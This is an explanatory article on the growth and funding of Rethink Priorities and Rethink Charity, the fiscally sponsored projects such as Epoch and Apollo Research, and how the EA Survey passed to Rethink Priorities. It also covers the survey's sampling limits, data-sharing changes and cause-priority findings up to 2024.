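
| Year | Rethink Priorities: revenue | Rethink Priorities: expenses | Rethink Charity: revenue | Rethink Charity: expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.2 | 0.5 (from May) | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
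| 2023 | 20.9 | 14.3 | 0.04 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 20.6 | 20.4 | closed | closed |

Rethink Charity was smaller than it looks in the table, because $7.0 million of its $7.2 million in expenses in 2022 were grants to others. The totals for Rethink Priorities also include money for projects it sponsored, but it had a large staff of its own. It grew to nearly 50 full-time equivalents in 2022, the year it began working on AI governance, and to 70 core staff by mid-2023.

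A few large sources provided most of the money. About half of the $42.5 million in grants that Grantable found for 2020 to 2024 came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It manages giving accounts for other donors, so its name is little help in identifying who chose to support the work. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, gave another $6.9 million in 2023 and 2024.

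In 2022 Rethink Priorities also began hosting other people's projects through a new Special Projects team, separate from its own operations staff. The team incubates internal projects until they end or become independent. It also sponsors outside projects for a fee, handling their hiring, budgets, accounts and contracts while their founders keep control of the work. Hurford and Davis had much the same freedom inside Rethink Charity, but the new programme had dedicated staff and charged a fee from the beginning.

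One of the first projects was Epoch, which studies trends in artificial intelligence, such as the growth in the size of models. Rethink Priorities helped launch and then sponsored it. A later project was Apollo Research, which tests how AI models behave and studies their inner workings. Sponsorship brought in large sums that Rethink Priorities could not spend on its own research. In 2023, Good Ventures gave Rethink Priorities $1.96 million for Epoch's work. In 2024, Good Ventures made three more grants, totaling $4.5 million, that were wholly or partly for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Rethink Priorities then housed.

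Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports that the programme's team supported ten projects in 2024, among them Epoch, Apollo Research, the Insect Welfare Research Society and Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. The projects had 39 staff at the end of the year, about four times as many as Rethink Priorities had when it decided to leave Rethink Charity. The projects' direct costs were $6.4 million, nearly a third of Rethink Priorities' spending.

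Hurford, by then named Wildeford, led the charity jointly with Davis until July 2024, when Davis became sole chief executive. That year expenses rose by $6 million while revenue stayed almost flat, and the surplus fell from $6.6 million to about $221,000. The charity still had $15.1 million in net assets at the end of 2024, and in 2025 Davis was raising money for the next year's research.

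## How did the EA Survey pass to Rethink Priorities?

Rethink Priorities' researchers were analysing the EA Survey by 2018, but the survey remained a Rethink Charity project in name until the two organizations separated in 2020. Neither seems to have announced a handover.

### What the survey asks, and who answers

The survey asks people in effective altruism about their age, education, work, diet, politics and moral views. It also asks how they found the movement, how much they donate and which causes they think deserve the most resources. Anyone can take it online, but the analysts keep only the people who accept the description "effective altruist", however loosely. In 2019 respondents also had to say that they subscribed to the movement's basic ideas and were answering sincerely.

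The organizers recruit people by sharing the survey link as widely as they can. McGeoch and Hurford wrote in *EA Survey 2017 Series* that the team contacted more than 300 individuals and groups to get it into newsletters, forums, mailing lists and Facebook groups. Each link carried a tag, so the team could see where respondents came from.

Nobody has a list of everyone in the movement, so the team can't draw a random sample or correct for groups that are overrepresented. The mix of respondents depends heavily on who shares the survey link. In 2014, 288 of the 813 people in the analysis came from LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. In 2018, according to *EA Survey 2018 Series*, only 22 of 3,537 came from LessWrong, while 1,228 came from the EA Newsletter.

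Such shifts can change the results. In the first survey, 21% of respondents from LessWrong were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 35% of those from the main EA Facebook group. They can also change the totals. The number of respondents fell from 2,352 in 2015 to 1,837 in 2017, and a reader of Gertsch (2017), part of the *EA Survey 2017 Series*, asked whether the movement was shrinking. The survey team replied that it didn't know, but suggested that people might be tired of surveys. The total rose to a record in 2018, but much of the increase probably came from the newsletter, which had brought in surprisingly few people in 2017.

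The 2014 team tried random sampling on a small scale, offering 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group a chance to win $250, but only 28 responded. Hurford, Reese and colleagues, in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, found no significant differences between these 28 and the respondents who had come from the group on their own. With so few responses, however, even a gap of 19 percentage points in the share of students was not significant. The team thought its recruitment was the best possible at the time, but Bernadette Young and Gregory Lewis, who gave feedback on the report, disagreed.

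David Moss, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, later estimated how much of the movement the survey reaches. Moss (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, compared the number of respondents from several groups with the size of those groups:

- 613 respondents said they were members of the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts (40%).
- 907 said they belonged to a local group, and organizers reported 2,124 regular attendees (43%).
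- 11 of 28 people in a poll of staff at three EA organizations had taken the survey (39%).

Moss concluded that the movement had roughly 6,500 active members, and that the survey reached about 40% of highly engaged people and a smaller share of less engaged people. The survey is therefore much better evidence about the highly engaged than about the rest of the movement.

### Who ran the first survey?

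The best available evidence on who ran the first EA Survey comes from Hurford and colleagues, who worked on it. They wrote at the time that "a team from .impact and Charity Science" released the survey in May 2014. According to the EA Forum's wiki page on LEAN, the network for local groups, LEAN ran the 2014 survey, but the same page dates LEAN to 2015.

Tom Ash of .impact collected the data, and Hurford did most of the analysis with help from Moss, Jacy Reese and Robert Krzyzanowski. They kept collection and analysis separate to avoid bias, and excluded responses received after Ash saw a draft of the results.

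LEAN probably got the credit partly because Ash later introduced it to the public. The survey team also used the responses to create the first profiles on the EA Hub and to put respondents in touch with local groups, the kind of work LEAN later did. In 2017, Rethink Charity simplified the history by listing the 2014 and 2015 surveys as its own, under its former name of .impact, and leaving out Charity Science.

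### The work moved before the name

The credits on the published reports changed as follows:

| Edition | Whose project | Who did the analysis | Respondents analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rethink Charity | Hurford and Michael Sadowsky | 1,837 |
| 2018 | Rethink Charity | Rethink Priorities | 2,607 |
| 2019 | Rethink Charity | Rethink Priorities | 2,513 |
| 2020 | Rethink Priorities | Rethink Priorities | at least 1,500 or so |

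The 2020 figure is an estimate. Moss later recalled that about 900 people, or 60%, had agreed to receive a follow-up survey, which implies that about 1,500 answered that question.

The 2017 survey opened in April and closed in June. In *The 2017 Effective Altruism Survey* (2017), .impact described it as its own all-volunteer project. The group changed its name to Rethink Charity while the survey was still open.

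Who ran the 2018 edition is less clear. In March, Rethink Charity was hiring and gathering volunteers for the survey, and it told donors about this separately from the launch of Rethink Priorities. Tee Barnett wrote in *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey!* (2018) that Rethink Charity conducted the survey. Hurford signed a reminder, *Last chance to participate in the 2018 EA Survey* (2018), on behalf of "the Rethink Charity survey team". But in December, Hurford and Davis wrote in Rethink Priorities' plans for 2019, "We ran the EA Survey".

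The reports support a narrower claim. Lauren Whetstone, who was not on the staff list in those plans, collected the data and wrote the demographics report, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. Moss's *How do people get involved in EA?*, another report in the series, credits the analysis to Moss, Hurford and Neil Dullaghan, all at Rethink Priorities. Rethink Charity's February 2019 briefing also credited Rethink Priorities with analysis. Hurford worked on the survey and belonged to both organizations, so "we" was a natural word to use, but it made Rethink Priorities' part sound larger than it was.

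By 2019 the claim was much more accurate. Moss ran that year's survey, and Dullaghan wrote several of the reports. But the first report, *EA Survey 2019 Series*, still carried Rethink Charity's name, and Rethink Charity announced the survey to donors as part of its own news.

Funders made the same distinction. In EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019), the managers of a fund for EA infrastructure wrote that Rethink Charity had historically run the survey. They gave $15,000 to "Rethink" to design and run the new edition, and listed a separate $12,000 grant to Rethink Priorities. On 26 June 2020, days before Rethink Priorities began operating on its own, Moss still credited the survey to Rethink Charity.

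Moss's two jobs help explain why the name on the survey reports was slow to change. As research director for all of Rethink Charity, Moss was best placed to run the survey, but from 2018 was also on Rethink Priorities' staff. While Rethink Charity and Rethink Priorities were part of one legal organization, it made little practical difference whose name was on the reports.

In May 2020, Rethink Charity told donors that it and Rethink Priorities would keep collaborating on the EA Survey. But in the credits of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, Moss and Jacob Schmiess called the survey a project of Rethink Priorities and did not mention Rethink Charity. Rethink Charity acknowledges the change most clearly in *Our Projects*, which lists the survey among past projects and describes it as "now a project of Rethink Priorities".

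There was also little to hand over. In 2017, .impact had promised that the results would not belong to any one person or organization, and the team had published its anonymized data and code. Apart from past respondents' contact details, the main assets were the survey's name and the people who knew how to run it, most of whom had already moved to Rethink Priorities.

### More for CEA, less for the public

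CEA became more involved in the survey over the same years. In 2014, Hurford's team failed to get CEA to distribute the survey link, which they blamed partly on their own poor planning. CEA helped with distribution in 2017 and 2018. For the 2019 edition, it also helped choose the questions, checked the privacy arrangements and offered a $1,000 prize for the winner to donate. EA Funds gave CEA $5,000 that year to buy extra analysis from Rethink.

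The rules on data then changed in CEA's favour. Rethink Priorities (2020) announced that it would share every response with CEA, including names and email addresses, unless the respondent opted out on the first page. The announcement gave no reason for this change. Rethink Priorities also stopped publishing an anonymized dataset. Opting out was easy, but people often accept such terms without much thought. In 2019, one respondent admitted to only skimming the privacy policy before agreeing to it.

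When a reader asked about the end of the public dataset, Rethink Priorities said that preparing the data took time and that some people might avoid the survey if they thought others could identify them. To keep respondents anonymous, the team had to obscure the data so heavily that outsiders could no longer reproduce many of its analyses, although allowing them to do so had been one of the main reasons for publishing the data. Rethink Priorities offered to produce additional summary figures on request instead.

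A reader had already raised privacy concerns in 2019, saying that data scientists in the movement did not consider the public data properly anonymous. The team answered that it removed names, contact details and cities, and grouped countries and incomes into broad categories. After the 2020 announcement, readers suggested statistical methods that protect individuals by adding random noise to answers or results. Rethink Priorities had considered publishing simulated data, but said this would take even more time.

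The change made it harder for outsiders to analyse the survey. Soon after the first survey, an outsider had used the public data to build *Effective altruism survey results*, a web page where anyone could make charts and compare groups. The outsider also doubted that the survey was worth the time it took, given how little anyone knew about whether the sample was representative. Under the new rules, a sceptic like this would have to ask Rethink Priorities for the figures.

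### An example: changing causes

In the 2019 EA Survey, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Dullaghan reported in Rethink Charity's series that 57% of those who switched had started with global poverty, and about 54% had moved towards protecting the long-term future, which includes preventing catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. For groups that introduce people to the movement, this is evidence that many members won't stay with the cause that first attracted them.

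The exact percentages are less reliable. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched, and the survey reaches a larger share of them, so the share in the whole movement was probably lower than 42%. The survey also misses people who have left the movement. The question about switching did not ask people to name their current cause, so Dullaghan partly inferred it from another question, which made them choose one of five broad areas.

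The answers also depended on the form of that question. The long-term future came first, with 41%, when respondents had to choose a single area, but global poverty received the most votes as the top priority when they rated a longer list of specific causes.

Comparing different years avoids relying on people's memories, but it requires stable questions. Respondents have rated causes on the same five-point scale since 2015, and six causes, including global poverty, animal welfare and AI, were on every list through 2020. Others came and went. The team split the risks to humanity's survival into narrower categories in 2018, for example, and dropped improving rationality and decision-making in 2020. (There was no survey in 2016.)

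Among the causes that stayed in the survey, Rethink Priorities found that support for global poverty had fallen since 2015, while support for AI risk and animal welfare had risen. This fits the 2019 answers about switching causes. But Moss and Schmiess warned that different people might be answering each year, so the averages could shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The 2022 and 2024 editions

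Rethink Priorities made the next edition much shorter. According to Rethink Priorities' *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022), testers finished it in ten minutes or less, compared with an average of about 20 minutes in 2020. People who had taken the 2020 survey and shared their data with CEA could have some answers filled in automatically.

Many of the questions came word for word from other EA organizations. Some readers disliked the result, and one complained that too many questions allowed only one answer. Moss replied that organizations usually want to know which factor matters most, and that asking people to rate every factor would take too long.

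Readers again asked about using a random sample. Moss explained that Rethink Priorities had surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States for another purpose and found only about 150 who plausibly knew what effective altruism was. No more than three of them seemed to have any real involvement. Finding enough members this way would take an enormous survey, so the team tests for particular biases instead. For example, the team had checked whether the careers adviser 80,000 Hours looked influential only because it had sent people to the survey. With those people left out, respondents still rated 80,000 Hours as very important.

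Rethink Priorities analysed the movement's reaction to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, before it published the main survey results. In the meantime, it gave organizations custom analyses of the main survey on request. There was no public dataset, so organizations that asked could see results before everyone else.

About 1,850 people took part in the 2024 EA Survey. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, by Ballan, summarizes Julie Pedersen and Moss's findings on causes. Around 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. Only AI risks and animal welfare had gained support steadily since being added to the list of causes. Support for several others, including climate change and mental health, was at its lowest level yet.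 Respondents' engagement in the movement predicted their priorities far better than their demographics did.

A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025. The 2024 edition appears to be the latest.
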